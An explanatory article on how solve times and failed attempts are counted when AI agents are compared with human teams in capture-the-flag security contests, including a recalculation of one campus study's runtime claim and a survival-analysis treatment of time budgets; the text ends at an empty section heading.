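# Comparing AI agents with human competitors on time: how solve times and failed attempts are counted

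## What does it take to put an agent and a human team on one clock?

A capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a computer security contest in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable software, recover encrypted messages or work out how unfamiliar programs function. They prove each success by submitting a hidden string of text called a flag. The DEF CON security conference has run a well-known CTF since 1996.

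Here, an AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it repeatedly issue commands, read the output and choose the next command, with little or no human help. Some agents have competed against human teams in live events. Researchers have also run agents on a contest's challenges outside the event and compared the results with the human scoreboard. In both cases, it is hard to compare how much time each side needed because agents and human teams leave different records. Someone has to convert one kind of record into the other before plotting them on the same graph.

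### How a CTF keeps score

Most CTFs use the Jeopardy format, in which organisers publish a set of self-contained challenges and teams tackle them in more or less any order. Each challenge is a file to download, a server to attack, or both. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found this format in more than 87% of the 879 events on CTFtime, a community website that lists contests. An event has a fixed length, most often a day or two. Each flag earns points, usually more for a harder challenge. According to CTFtime's *CTF WTF*, the team with the most points when time runs out wins.

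Some organisers fix the points for each flag in advance. Others lower them as the hours pass or as more teams find the solution, and some add a bonus for first blood, the first solution of a challenge by anyone. Fixed points make it much easier for a researcher to add an agent afterwards. An agent that ran the following week cannot sensibly collect a bonus for being first, and if it had been present, its solutions might have lowered the points other teams got for the same flags.

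During the event, a public scoreboard plots points against hours since the start. U.S. Cyber Range's *Scoreboard Page* describes the usual display, with one coloured line per team and a dot wherever the team completed a challenge. Each line stays flat until the team submits a correct flag, then steps up by the value of that challenge. The line's height at the right-hand edge is the team's final score, and a fast team's steps are far to the left.

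Speed usually affects rank only when teams are tied on points. In an example from CTFd, a software platform for running CTFs, two teams solve the same challenge five minutes apart. Both have 100 points, and the earlier team ranks higher. rCTF, another platform, compares the times of the tied teams' last solutions. Tie-breaking can have a large effect on rank when many competitors solve nearly every challenge. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports a 48-hour contest in which four agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges and finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, separated only by time.

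All these rules use the time at which a flag arrived. A rarer rule, in EC-Council's *Understanding CTF Scoring Rules*, breaks ties by the total time a team spent inside the challenges, including repeat launches. This is much closer to how agents' time is counted.

### Two kinds of record

Scoreboard data show little about how a human team spent its time. CTFtime's *JSON scoreboard feed* describes a format that organisers can use to send results to the website. It can record the points and time for each solved task, the time of the team's last accepted flag and, in an optional log, wrong submissions. It has no field for hours spent on an unsolved task, so a team that worked on a challenge all night and submitted nothing looks the same as a team that never opened it.

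Even for solved challenges, a timestamp shows only when a team succeeded, not how much effort it took. Teams split the challenges among their members and work on several at once, as Janse van Rensburg and Baker note, and players can come and go during the event. If one flag arrives at noon and the next at two, the second may have taken ten minutes or most of the morning. Some organisers also know when a participant first opened a challenge, which helps, but the scoreboard curve doesn't use that information. The curve shows wall-clock time, which is all the time since the start, including dinner, sleep and dead ends.

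An agent leaves a much fuller record than a human team. The record is divided into attempts, each a single run on one challenge that ends with the flag or in failure. Operators cap each attempt because an agent that is stuck may otherwise continue indefinitely with no realistic chance of success. *Setting Limits*, a page of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists the available caps: minutes, messages, calls to the model, tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter usage) and dollars. When a run hits its cap, the software ends it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect. A failed attempt therefore has a recorded duration, which a human team's failure does not.

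That duration is the attempt's runtime, which the same software can measure as clock time or as "working time". Working time leaves out most of the waiting, such as when the model's provider is limiting requests or a person has yet to approve an action, so a run can last much longer by the clock than by its working time. A human team's hours include the time its members spend waiting.

Many of these attempts also took place outside the event. An operator may run the challenges one by one, on six machines at once, or over several days. Each attempt then has a duration but no start time on the event's clock. Any curve that plots such an agent against "hours since the start" is therefore a reconstruction that depends on choices made by whoever draws it.

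### The choices behind the curve

The clock can start at different points for an agent and a human team. For a human team it starts with the event, whether or not anyone is at the keyboard. For an agent it can start with the event, when the operators switch the agent on, or afresh with every challenge. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that joined a 64-day CTF on day 51 and scored 11,500 points in 60 hours, operating for 24 of them. Depending on the clock, it reached that score in the eighth week of the contest, 60 hours after joining, or after 24 hours of operation. The paper, which is the developer's own account, compares the 60 hours with the 31 to 54 days in which the three leading human teams reached 16,000 points. Those days include every night and any day on which nobody played.

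Evaluators must next decide whether to place the agent's runs end to end or start them all at time zero. If an agent spends an hour on each of 20 challenges, placing the runs end to end gives a cumulative runtime of 20 hours, as if one copy of the agent took the challenges in turn. Starting them all at zero gives one hour, as if 20 copies worked in parallel. Agents can be used either way, but the end-to-end method also requires choosing an order for the challenges, because separate runs don't have one.

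Comparing an agent with a human team on time requires a rule for counting failed runs. One can leave them out, count the minutes each one took, or count the full time budget for each, however early it ended. The last two can give very different results because agents often stop well before the limit. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on 153 everyday online tasks with a 30-minute limit, reports that failed runs by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically lasted 540 seconds, and that only 17% of all that agent's runs reached the limit without passing. Counting 30 minutes for each failure would more than triple the time recorded for a typical one. Agents may keep trying for longer in a CTF than on web errands, but the two methods agree only if failed runs last until the time limit. A budget set in dollars or tokens must also be converted to hours before it can be counted as time.

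Repeated attempts raise a related problem. If an agent fails twice on a challenge and succeeds the third time, counting only the successful run understates the time it took to get the flag, which includes all three runs. A human team can also start over as often as it likes, but its clock keeps running. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Anthropic's published CTF results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved up to 30 trials on certain challenges.

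Finally, the clock can stop at the end of the event, at the agent's last flag, or when the agent has used up its last budget, and the choice can change the agent's rank. The same developers entered their agent in the Dragos OT CTF, a 48-hour contest about industrial control systems, and paused it after 24 hours. The agent was in first place at hours seven to eight, but the human teams kept playing after the pause, and it finished sixth.

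### One set of runs, four curves

A small invented example shows how much the comparison depends on two of these choices, whether to add or overlay the runs and how to count the failures. A contest has three challenges: A for 100 points, B for 200 and C for 300. The human team submits the flag for A after 30 minutes, C after 1 hour 40 minutes and B after 3 hours 20 minutes.

The agent attempts each challenge once, in alphabetical order, with a two-hour limit for each. It solves A in 20 minutes, gives up on B after 30 minutes without finding a flag, and solves C in 40 minutes. Its final score is 400 points, however the times are counted. The table shows when each curve reaches a given score, in hours and minutes.

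| Curve | 100 points | 400 points | 600 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team, event clock | 0:30 | 1:40 | 3:20 |
| Agent, runs overlaid | 0:20 | 0:40 | never |
| Agent, runs added, failure left out | 0:20 | 1:00 | never |
| Agent, runs added, failure at its actual length | 0:20 | 1:30 | never |
| Agent, runs added, failure at full budget | 0:20 | 3:00 | never |

The human team reaches 400 points at 1:40. The agent's behaviour is the same on all four of its curves, but it reaches 400 points between ten minutes and an hour before the human team on three of them, and 80 minutes after the team on the fourth.

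The two choices also interact. In the overlay, the failure on B delays no other run, so the time counted for it doesn't affect when the agent scores its points. In a queue, the failure delays every success after it, so its position matters. If the agent had tried B last, it would have reached 400 points after one hour under all three ways of counting the failure, and counting the full budget would only have added a flat stretch at the end of the line.

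Each row measures a different time, and any of them could be worth knowing. The overlay gives the shortest wait for someone who can run three copies at once. Leaving out the failure gives the running time of the successes alone, which is an odd comparison with a human time that includes every dead end. Counting the failure at its actual length gives the time a single copy would have needed in that order. The full-budget charge adds another hour and a half of work on B that the agent did not do. A reader who sees only the finished curve cannot tell which of these times it shows.

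### Three claims that sound alike

Reports about fast agents tend to run together three statements that need different evidence.

One claim is that the agent scored more. Checking it requires the final points and the hours, attempts and money each side had available, but not a common time axis. In the example, the claim is false because the human team won by 600 points to 400.

Another possible claim is that the agent was faster on the challenges it solved. This means comparing times challenge by challenge and openly excluding the failures. The agent took 20 minutes for A and 40 for C, but whether that beats the human team is less clear than the table suggests. The team submitted the flag for C 70 minutes after the flag for A, but a member may have been working on C from the first minute, or may have opened it only ten minutes before submitting the flag. Human working times therefore have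 to come from a source other than the scoreboard. The claim also covers only the challenges the agent solved, which may well be the ones that suit it.

The third claim is that the agent reached a given score sooner. A reader can check this by drawing a horizontal line across the curves at, say, 400 points and seeing which curve reaches it first. Of the three claims, this is the closest to what people mean by winning a race, but it also depends most on the choices above. In the example, it is true in some rows and false in others.

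Real results also show that speed and final standing can differ. At the Dragos event, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent was the first competitor to reach 10,000 points, after 5.42 hours and about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team. This compares how soon competitors reached a given score on a shared clock, and an agent can lead on that measure and still finish sixth. Petrov and Volkov also report standings and speed separately. In their contest, most of the agents outperformed most of the human teams, but on speed the agents only matched the best human teams.

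*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a contest on a university campus that an advanced agent beats most human teams in about a fifth of the cumulative runtime. This conclusion combines a claim about points with a claim about time, and the meaning of the time claim depends on how the paper adds up the agent's hours.

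## How did one live competition count its agents' hours?

Tang and colleagues' claim about a fifth of the runtime comes from a 24-hour CTF that 95 people attended in person. Its 17 challenges, worth a total of 7,700 points, were new, so their solutions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers studied how the players worked with an AI assistant. They also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges and plotted agents and human teams on one chart of points against hours.

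The event appears to be TribeCTF 2025, held at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. The university's *Code, Crack, Conquer* (2025) describes a competition that was also a study of people working with a custom AI agent. It reports just under 100 participants from nine universities and 18 problems, one more than the paper.

### The human teams

The number of teams has to be inferred from the solve rates. Tang and colleagues list the percentage of teams that solved each challenge, from 86.05% for the easiest down to 2.33% and zero. Every figure is a whole multiple of 1/43, which suggests 43 teams of about 2.2 people each. That team size is plausible for this contest, since William & Mary's *TribeCTF 2024* (2024) gives 33 teams and 70 participants for the previous year, or 2.1 people per team.

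The same solve rates add up to an average of 4.3 of the 17 challenges solved per team. Many players were beginners. Among participants who reported no expertise in either AI or CTFs, 85% completed one challenge or none. Beating "most human teams" was therefore fairly easy in this competition, and the agents' places near the top of the scoreboard are better evidence of their strength.

Many of the human players also had AI help. The researchers built a chat assistant that offered the same three Anthropic language models that powered the autonomous agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Of the 41 people who joined the study, 38 left chat logs. According to William & Mary, participants could also use other AI platforms.

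Those players relied heavily on the assistant. Their most common approach was to paste in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, the typical player sent back its output 23 seconds later. The chart therefore compares agents working alone with a human field in which many people used the same models, and it can't show how fast people would have been without that help.

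### The agents and the rule

One of the four agents was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding assistant. Two came from academic work on CTFs, one from New York University (NYU) and one from a benchmark called Cybench. The fourth was a proprietary security agent whose developers had finished near the top of an AI-only CTF in November 2025. Each agent ran with each of the three models, making 12 agent "teams".

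An agent had up to three attempts at a challenge. An attempt ended when the agent produced a valid flag or exhausted its budget, and the budget rose with each attempt. With Sonnet 4.5 it was $3 for the first attempt, $5 for the second and $10 for the third. With Opus 4.1, a more expensive model, it was $10, $15 and $20, and with the cheap Haiku 3.5 it was $1, $3 and $5. Failing all three attempts could therefore cost $18 with Sonnet, $45 with Opus and $9 with Haiku.

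To place each agent on the chart, Tang and colleagues counted one time per challenge, either the time to the agent's first successful solve or, if it failed, "the full time budget". They added these times in sequence and used the running total as the agent's position on an axis labelled "Hours Since CTF Start".

This method counts each failed attempt as one full time budget, though some solver competitions count it as two. The axis label is accurate only for the human teams, because the agents' hours are cumulative runtime.

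### The scores

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 did best. It solved 12 challenges for 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues report that this took "roughly four hours of cumulative runtime" and cost $95.32. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, level with a human team in third place. The proprietary agent with Opus 4.1 scored 4,300, enough for fifth.

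The model mattered at least as much as the agent. With Haiku 3.5, the proprietary agent fell from 4,900 points to 1,100, the same score as the NYU agent with that model.

Tang and colleagues then asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in. The agent and the person solved two of them together, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. The account of this second round gives no times for either.

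One of the two rescued challenges was a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag after the right password. The agent's test machine had no display, so the program would not start, and the agent used the rest of its budget trying to make it run. The person steered it towards reading the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and told it to look further once it had understood the decryption step. Under the rule, all the time the agent spent trying to get around the missing display counts as time spent failing the challenge.

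### How long the money lasted

The rule refers to a time budget, but Tang and colleagues list their budgets in dollars. So the time counted for a failure is presumably however long the money lasted, which depends on the model's price, how quickly the agent uses tokens and how long it waits for programs to finish.

With Haiku 3.5, the proprietary agent solved none of the three reverse-engineering challenges, which ask players to work out how a compiled program functions, and neither of the two web challenges. Its published mean cost in each category was exactly $9.00, the sum of the three Haiku budgets, so it used up all three attempts on each of these challenges.

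Those $9 lasted an average of 233 minutes on failed reverse-engineering challenges and 204 minutes on failed web challenges. With Sonnet 4.5, the same agent had twice as much money for each failure, yet its figures imply that a typical failure lasted only about two hours. A dollar buys more tokens from a cheaper model, so a dollar budget can add more hours for a weaker, cheaper system. A limit in minutes would have avoided this.

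By contrast, many of Claude Code's runs must have stopped with money left. With Haiku 3.5, it also failed all three reverse-engineering challenges, but at a mean cost of 54 cents out of the available $9. With Sonnet 4.5, six failures at $18 each would have cost $108, but its mean costs imply a total of about $57 for all 17 challenges, including the 11 it solved.

It is unclear how the rule applies to such runs, because Tang and colleagues treat failing a challenge and exhausting the budget as the same event. The difference could be large. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 spent about $15 an hour, so $18 would last 73 minutes. Counting that full time for each of its six failures would give about 7.3 hours, nearly twice the 3.9 hours that its mean times by category imply for all 17 challenges. The proprietary agent with Haiku 3.5 spent its whole budget, so the full-budget time and the actual time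 on a failure are the same.

The agents' runtimes are also hard to compare because the agents ran on different hardware. The proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves, on a server with 64 processor cores and 756 gigabytes of memory. Claude Code and the NYU agent ran on a virtual machine with eight cores and 7.4 gigabytes. With Sonnet 4.5, both Claude Code and the proprietary agent solved all three cryptography challenges, but the proprietary agent averaged 47 minutes despite the larger machine, while Claude Code averaged 3.

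The gap is harder to explain because the proprietary agent spent only 20 cents per cryptography challenge on the model, less than Claude Code's 29 cents. It seems to have spent most of the 47 minutes on something other than using the model, perhaps running a slow program or waiting for a response. The published averages do not break that time down by activity.

### Order, retries and prompts

Tang and colleagues do not state the order in which they added the challenges. Their rule therefore determines an agent's total runtime but not when each solution appears on its curve.

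If an agent needed more than one attempt, their phrase "time to the first successful solve" could mean the length of the successful attempt alone, or it could include the failed attempts before it. Whether retries should count at all depends partly on whether the attempts could have run at the same time.

This ambiguity does not matter for the leading agent. If each of its five failures cost the full $18, less than $3 is left over in every category, so none of its 12 successes can have followed a failed first attempt. The same agent needed retries with Opus 4.1. It spent about $131.55 on the three reverse-engineering challenges and solved one. The two failures cost $45 each, which leaves about $41.55 for the success. The first two attempts together allowed only $25, so the agent must have found that flag on its third. The solve's place on the time axis depends on whether the two earlier attempts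 count.

Claude Code's results involved another kind of retry, in which the researchers prepared six versions of its instructions and reported the one that performed best. The versions differed only slightly, but in ways that could affect time. One told the agent to stop once it had spent a given sum, one asked it not to exceed a given number of minutes, and one urged it not to give up too early. Claude Code's total excludes the time spent on the other five versions. Someone who already had a good prompt would not need to repeat that work, but a human team could not play the same contest six times and submit its best result.

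### Fourteen hours of work

Tang and colleagues do not publish total runtimes, but the totals can be calculated from their averages. Multiplying the mean minutes per challenge in each category by the number of challenges gives the agent's total time on that category, and the same method gives its total cost. The table shows these totals for the leading agent, the proprietary one with Sonnet 4.5. The last column shows what its failures would have cost if each had used up all three budgets.

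| Category | Solved | Total minutes | Total cost | Failures at $18 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 2 of 3 | 167 | $20.49 | $18 |
| Cryptography | 3 of 3 | 141 | $0.60 | $0 |
| Forensics | 3 of 4 | 139 | $18.12 | $18 |
| Web | 2 of 2 | 16 | $0.42 | $0 |
| Other | 2 of 5 | 418 | $55.65 | $54 |
| All | 12 of 17 | 881 | $95.28 | $90 |

The total is 881 minutes, or 14.7 hours, well over three times the reported four hours. A separate set of averages, grouped by challenge difficulty, also gives 881 minutes. The cost calculated from these averages is within a few cents of the published $95.32, so they evidently cover all the challenges, including the failed ones.

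The costs also show that the agent's effort was uneven. It spent about $90 of the $95 on five challenges that earned no points, and roughly $5 in total on the 12 it solved. Tang and colleagues give "roughly four hours" and $95.32 in the same sentence, but the time may well cover only the successes, while the cost covers every attempt.

On that reading, the four hours are a solved-only time, a total that excludes time spent on failed challenges. This is consistent with the figures. The five cryptography and web challenges, all solved, took 157 minutes. The other seven successes would then have taken the remaining 83 minutes of the four hours, or about 12 minutes each, and the five failures would have taken another 641 minutes, or a little over two hours each.

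Under another reading, which keeps to the stated rule, the agent "reaches" 4,900 points when it finds its twelfth flag, regardless of what happens afterwards. If all five failures came at the end of the queue, the agent would reach 4,900 points after four hours, and the curve would then stay flat until 14.7 hours.

The paper does not make clear which reading is correct. The second requires all five failures to come after the last success. If someone had shuffled the 17 challenges, the chance of that order would have been 1 in 6,188. Running the easy challenges first would not have produced it either, because the agent failed one of the nine easy ones. Someone would almost have to sort the runs after seeing the results. The curve would then technically follow the rule but show the same four hours as if it counted only the time spent on solved challenges.

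Shuffling the order of the attempts gives a better idea of what the rule would normally produce. Any given failure comes before the last success in 12 out of 13 orders. If the successes took four hours and the failures 10.7, the agent would reach 4,900 points after 13.9 hours on average. The time could be as short as four hours, if every failure came last, or as long as 14.7 hours, if every failure came before the final success.

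A third possibility is that the researchers counted less time for each failure than the agent spent on it, but the four hours leave little time even for that. After the cryptography and web challenges, only 83 minutes remain for seven successes and all five failures. Even if the seven successes had taken no time, the failures could have counted for at most 17 minutes each on average.

The claim about a fifth of the runtime depends on the smaller figure, four hours. That is a fifth of 20 hours but a sixth of the 24-hour event, and Tang and colleagues do not state which human time they divided by. The larger figure, 14.7 hours, is about three-fifths of the full 24 hours, so on that count the agent still finishes well within the event but is no longer dramatically faster. If a human team had reached 4,900 points at hour ten, the agent would have beaten it by six hours using the four-hour figure,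 but could have lost to it by nearly five hours using the 14.7-hour figure.

The leading agent failed five of the 17 challenges, which must be the five that no agent solved. Three of those five went unsolved by all 43 human teams, and only one team solved each of the other two. The agent therefore spent its 10.7 hours of failed attempts on challenges that almost no one solved. A human team could give up on such a challenge after a few minutes, while the agent kept going until its money ran out.

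### How far the averages can be trusted

The same arithmetic gives totals for the other agents, with mixed success. The table shows each agent's hours for all 17 challenges, calculated once from the averages by category and once from the averages by difficulty. The two columns should match except for rounding.

| Agent and model | Solved | Hours, from categories | Hours, from difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
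| Proprietary, Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Proprietary, Opus 4.1 | 10 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| NYU, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| NYU, Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Proprietary, Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 57.3 | 57.1 |

The columns match closely for the proprietary agent with all three models. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 they differ by a third, so its total could be anywhere from 3.9 to 5.2 hours. Either figure is far below the proprietary agent's 14.7 hours, though Claude Code scored only 300 points lower. Comparing Claude Code's total with the four hours reported for the proprietary agent would wrongly suggest that the two worked at much the same pace.

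The costs contain a similar mismatch. For the leading agent, the averages by difficulty add up to about $77 instead of $95, and the gap is almost exactly one $18 failure. The most likely source is the figure for medium challenges. The agent failed three of the six, and at $18 per failure the mean would be at least $9, but the published mean is $6.33. A misprint there would explain the gap without affecting the times.

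Almost all the scores fit a scale of 300 points for an easy challenge, 500 for a medium one and 1,000 for a hard one. On that scale, nine easy, six medium and two hard challenges add up to exactly 7,700. The exception is the NYU agent with Sonnet 4.5. Tang and colleagues credit it with 4,300 points in their text, but its listed successes, five easy, one medium and one hard, are worth 3,000. With 4,300 points, it would tie with the agent in fifth place.

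Two sets of averages and the published cost all support the 14.7 hours, so these slips don't undermine that figure. However, they make it unwise to read much into small differences between the other agents.

### Where the charge would bite

Counting failed attempts makes the leading agent look slower but doesn't change its second-place rank, which is based on points. The agent could have earned all 4,900 of its points within the event under either total, with more than nine hours to spare even on the longer one.

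With Haiku 3.5, the same agent took about 57 hours in total, more than twice the length of the contest, so it would have run out of time. It spent 18.5 of those hours on the five reverse-engineering and web challenges, where it scored nothing. If its other nine failures lasted as long on average, failures took about 52 of the 57 hours and the three successes took the remaining five or six.

Whether the agent scores at all then depends on the order of the challenges. It would have 1,100 points by about hour six if it started with the three it solved, but it would finish on zero if it started with the ones it failed, because it would still be working on them when the event closed. The NYU agent with Haiku 3.5, at 29.7 hours, would also overrun, though by much less. A chart that gives either agent 1,100 points shows a score that a single copy, taking the challenges one at a time, might not have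 reached in 24 hours.

How failed attempts are counted matters less as agents fail less often, because an agent with no failures has the same total time whether failures count in full or not at all. Newer models do fail less often. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused challenges from an earlier study by RAND, a research institute, in which people using 2025 models had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code with the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each CTF challenge in under an hour.

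## What does a failure charged at full budget measure?

Suppose an agent would need T minutes to solve a challenge if nobody stopped it, and its operator stops every run at a budget of B minutes. A successful run counts as T minutes and a failed run charged at full budget counts as B minutes, so the time counted is always the smaller of the two, min(T, B). Medical researchers call the average of min(T, B) the restricted mean survival time.

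In clinical trials, many patients outlive the study. If a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year trial, researchers know only that she survived for more than five years. Statisticians call such a time censored. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* explains that censoring makes the ordinary mean survival time impossible to estimate, so researchers instead average the time each patient lived within a fixed period.

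Failed agent runs have the same problem. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) defines T as the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, or infinity if it never would. A run that reaches the limit without success shows only that T is greater than the limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) already applies the restricted mean to language models, but it measures how many steps they take before ending an episode, not how long they take to solve a task.

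### A lower bound on the solving time

Suppose an agent has a budget of 60 minutes per challenge, succeeds in a quarter of its runs, and averages 10 minutes in those successful runs. The average time charged is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 60 = 47.5 minutes.

Because min(T, B) never exceeds T, this average cannot exceed the true mean time to solve. The gap between them depends on when, if ever, the failed runs would have succeeded after minute 60, which nobody observed. If they had all succeeded at minute 70, the true mean would be 55 minutes. If they had all needed ten hours, it would be about seven and a half hours. If any would never have succeeded, it would be infinite. The solved-only average, 10 minutes, is lower still and covers only the successful runs.

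A lower bound can still be informative. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) describes two programs, each given 100 problems. Program A solves 99 in a second each and runs for ten days on the last without solving it. Program B runs for ten days on every problem and solves none. Most people would prefer A, but its true average could be worse than B's, since its last problem might take a century. If every run counts for at most ten days, A averages 2.4 hours and B averages 240 hours.

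Counting each failure as the full budget gives a restricted mean only if every challenge has the same time limit. The campus study's dollar budgets lasted different lengths of time with different models, so averages based on them are not directly comparable.

### From minutes per challenge to minutes per solution

The 47.5 minutes in the example is the average time per challenge attempted, and three of every four attempts produce no flag. The average time per flag is 190 minutes if the operator restarts the agent after every failure until it succeeds, and each run has a 25% chance of success regardless of earlier runs. Getting a flag then takes four runs on average, with the three failures taking 180 minutes in total and the success taking 10.

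In general, if p is the chance of success within the budget, there are (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success. Adding their time to the average length of a successful run gives:

expected time to a solution = average successful run + B × (1 − p)/p = E[min(T, B)] / p

E[ ] means the average, and 47.5 divided by 0.25 is again 190. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) derives this formula for comparing optimisation programs, which search for the best value of a mathematical function. It estimates the result by adding up the effort of all runs, successful or not, and dividing by the number of successes. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides a language model's average cost per attempt by its success rate. If only p and B are known, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an upper limit of B/p, here 240 minutes.

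The formula breaks down when the agent can never solve the challenge, because p is then zero. Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite in this case, while Hansen and colleagues leave the time undefined if no run has succeeded. It is hard to tell from a few failed runs whether the challenge is impossible for the agent or the agent was unlucky, because an agent with a 25% chance of success on each run will fail three times in a row 42% of the time.

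Restarts also help less when failures have a shared cause. The campus agent that could not open a graphical program would have lacked a display on every restart, so its attempts would not have had the independence that the formula requires.

A success rate taken across different challenges can be even more misleading. An agent that always solves one challenge in 10 minutes and never solves the other three would have the same results as in the example, with one success in four, 47.5 minutes per challenge and 190 minutes per solution. But restarting it would never produce a second flag. Hansen and colleagues therefore combine runs only across variants of the same problem, and warn that one much harder variant can dominate the average.

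CTF challenges differ by design, so dividing an agent's total time by its number of flags gives the average time spent per flag but doesn't predict the time to the next one. The leading campus agent spent 14.7 hours and captured 12 flags, or about 73 minutes per flag. The five challenges it failed might have taken a few more hours, or it might have been unable to solve them at all.

The formula can also make an agent look too slow, since restarting may be a bad strategy. If the failed runs in the example would all have succeeded at minute 70, letting them continue would give an average of 55 minutes, compared with 190 for stopping and restarting. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that when an evaluator imposes the budget and fewer than half the runs succeed within it, simulated restarts are likely to give too pessimistic an estimate.

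### Why the order matters

The order of the challenges, which the campus study did not report, changes an agent's score curve but not its total time. If an agent solves one challenge in 10 minutes and another in 20, and fails a third with a budget of 120 minutes, its total is 150 minutes in any order.

| Order | First flag | Last flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10-minute solve, 20-minute solve, failure | minute 10 | minute 30 |
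| 10-minute solve, failure, 20-minute solve | minute 10 | minute 150 |
| Failure, 10-minute solve, 20-minute solve | minute 130 | minute 150 |

The agent reaches its final score at minute 30 or minute 150, depending only on where the failure comes in the order. If the order is random, a given failure comes before the last success with probability s/(s + 1), where s is the number of challenges solved. That probability is two-thirds for an agent with two solves and 12 in 13 for the leading campus agent, which has 12. So the more challenges an agent solves, the more likely any one failure is to delay its final score.

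Attempting challenges in order of expected points divided by expected minutes, highest first, gives the largest expected area under the score curve. A challenge's expected points are its points multiplied by the chance of solving it, and its expected minutes are the restricted mean from above. Suppose challenges X and Y are next to each other in the queue. Putting X first delays Y's points by X's expected minutes, and vice versa, so X should go first if its ratio is higher. Repeating this comparison for every neighbouring pair sorts the whole queue.

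For example, suppose the agent solves an easy 300-point challenge 90% of the time, averaging 8 minutes when it succeeds, and a hard 1,000-point challenge 20% of the time, averaging an hour. If each failure is charged the full two-hour budget, the agent earns an average of about 14 points a minute on the easy challenge and about 2 on the hard one. It should start with the easy one, even though that one is worth fewer points.

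An agent can see how many points a challenge is worth, but it has to guess its chances of solving it. Difficulty labels help only a little. Tang and colleagues publish average times and success rates for easy, medium and hard challenges, which can be used to calculate points per minute. With Sonnet 4.5, the proprietary agent earned about 8 points a minute on easy challenges, 6 on hard ones and 4 on medium ones. Claude Code, using the same model, earned about 15 on easy, 23 on hard and 12 on medium, so it would have done best to start with the hard ones. But there were only two hard challenges and each agent solved one, so a single different result could change either agent's ranking of the three levels.

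Other teams' progress is another clue, but what is easy for people may not be easy for agents. In the campus contest, 63% of human teams solved one of the cryptography challenges, but only a third of the agents did. A logic challenge was solved by 44% of human teams and 92% of the agents.

It may be possible to predict solving times more directly. Lotan and colleagues developed a method that, before an agent starts a task, predicts an upper limit on the number of steps it will need, then adjusts later limits based on the results. The limits are meant to hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. But the method learns from a long stream of tasks, while a CTF may have only 20 challenges, many of them unlike those the agent has just attempted.

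So an agent could probably beat a random order but not reliably find the best one. A curve that puts all the failures last relies on knowledge that no competitor had at the start. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the order before the runs or averaging over many random orders.

### The evaluator's budget

The budget affects the result even when it doesn't affect what the agent solves. In the three-challenge example, if the budget is cut from 120 minutes to 30, the agent still captures both flags, but its total time falls from 150 minutes to 60.

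The effect on the restart formula is just as large. Suppose all successful runs in the first example finish within 20 minutes. Cutting the budget from 60 minutes to 20 then leaves the success rate at 25%, but the average charge falls from 47.5 minutes to 17.5, and the time per solution falls from 190 minutes to 70. The agent is no better than before, because the whole reduction comes from stopping failed runs sooner. A five-minute budget would reduce the charge further but would also cut off some runs that would have succeeded.

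The restricted mean equals the area under the curve that shows the share of cases still unresolved at each moment, as *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* sets out for patients' survival. Each extra minute of budget therefore raises an agent's average by a fraction of a minute equal to the share of its runs still unsolved. If three-quarters of the runs stay unsolved through another hour of budget, that hour adds 45 minutes to the average. If the agent has already solved everything, the extra hour adds nothing.

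Evaluators can check how much their time budget affects the results without rerunning anything. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find flaws in source code, recalculates its results from the same runs for cut-offs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. Any run that had not finished by the cut-off counts as a failure. Evaluators could do the same with a CTF agent's solve times to find the shortest budget that still counts every flag the agent captured.

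It can't show how the agent would have behaved if it had known about the shorter deadline. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks, instead runs its agents separately with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving one over many rounds are different abilities.

One possible way to avoid the choice is to use the budget that gives the shortest expected time to a solution. Computer scientists have studied this problem for programs whose running time varies by chance. Restarting reduces the expected time if a run that has already lasted a while is expected to need longer to finish than a new run would. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) reports a case in which restarting the training of a small neural network after 418 passes through the data cut the expected training time by 40%.

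But finding the best cut-off requires knowing the distribution of running times, which is what the evaluator is trying to learn. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) warns that a badly chosen restart time can be much worse than never restarting. Someone who doesn't know the distribution can use a fixed sequence of gradually increasing cut-offs, which is never too far from the best choice. The campus study's rising budgets loosely resemble this sequence.

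### When an agent gives up early

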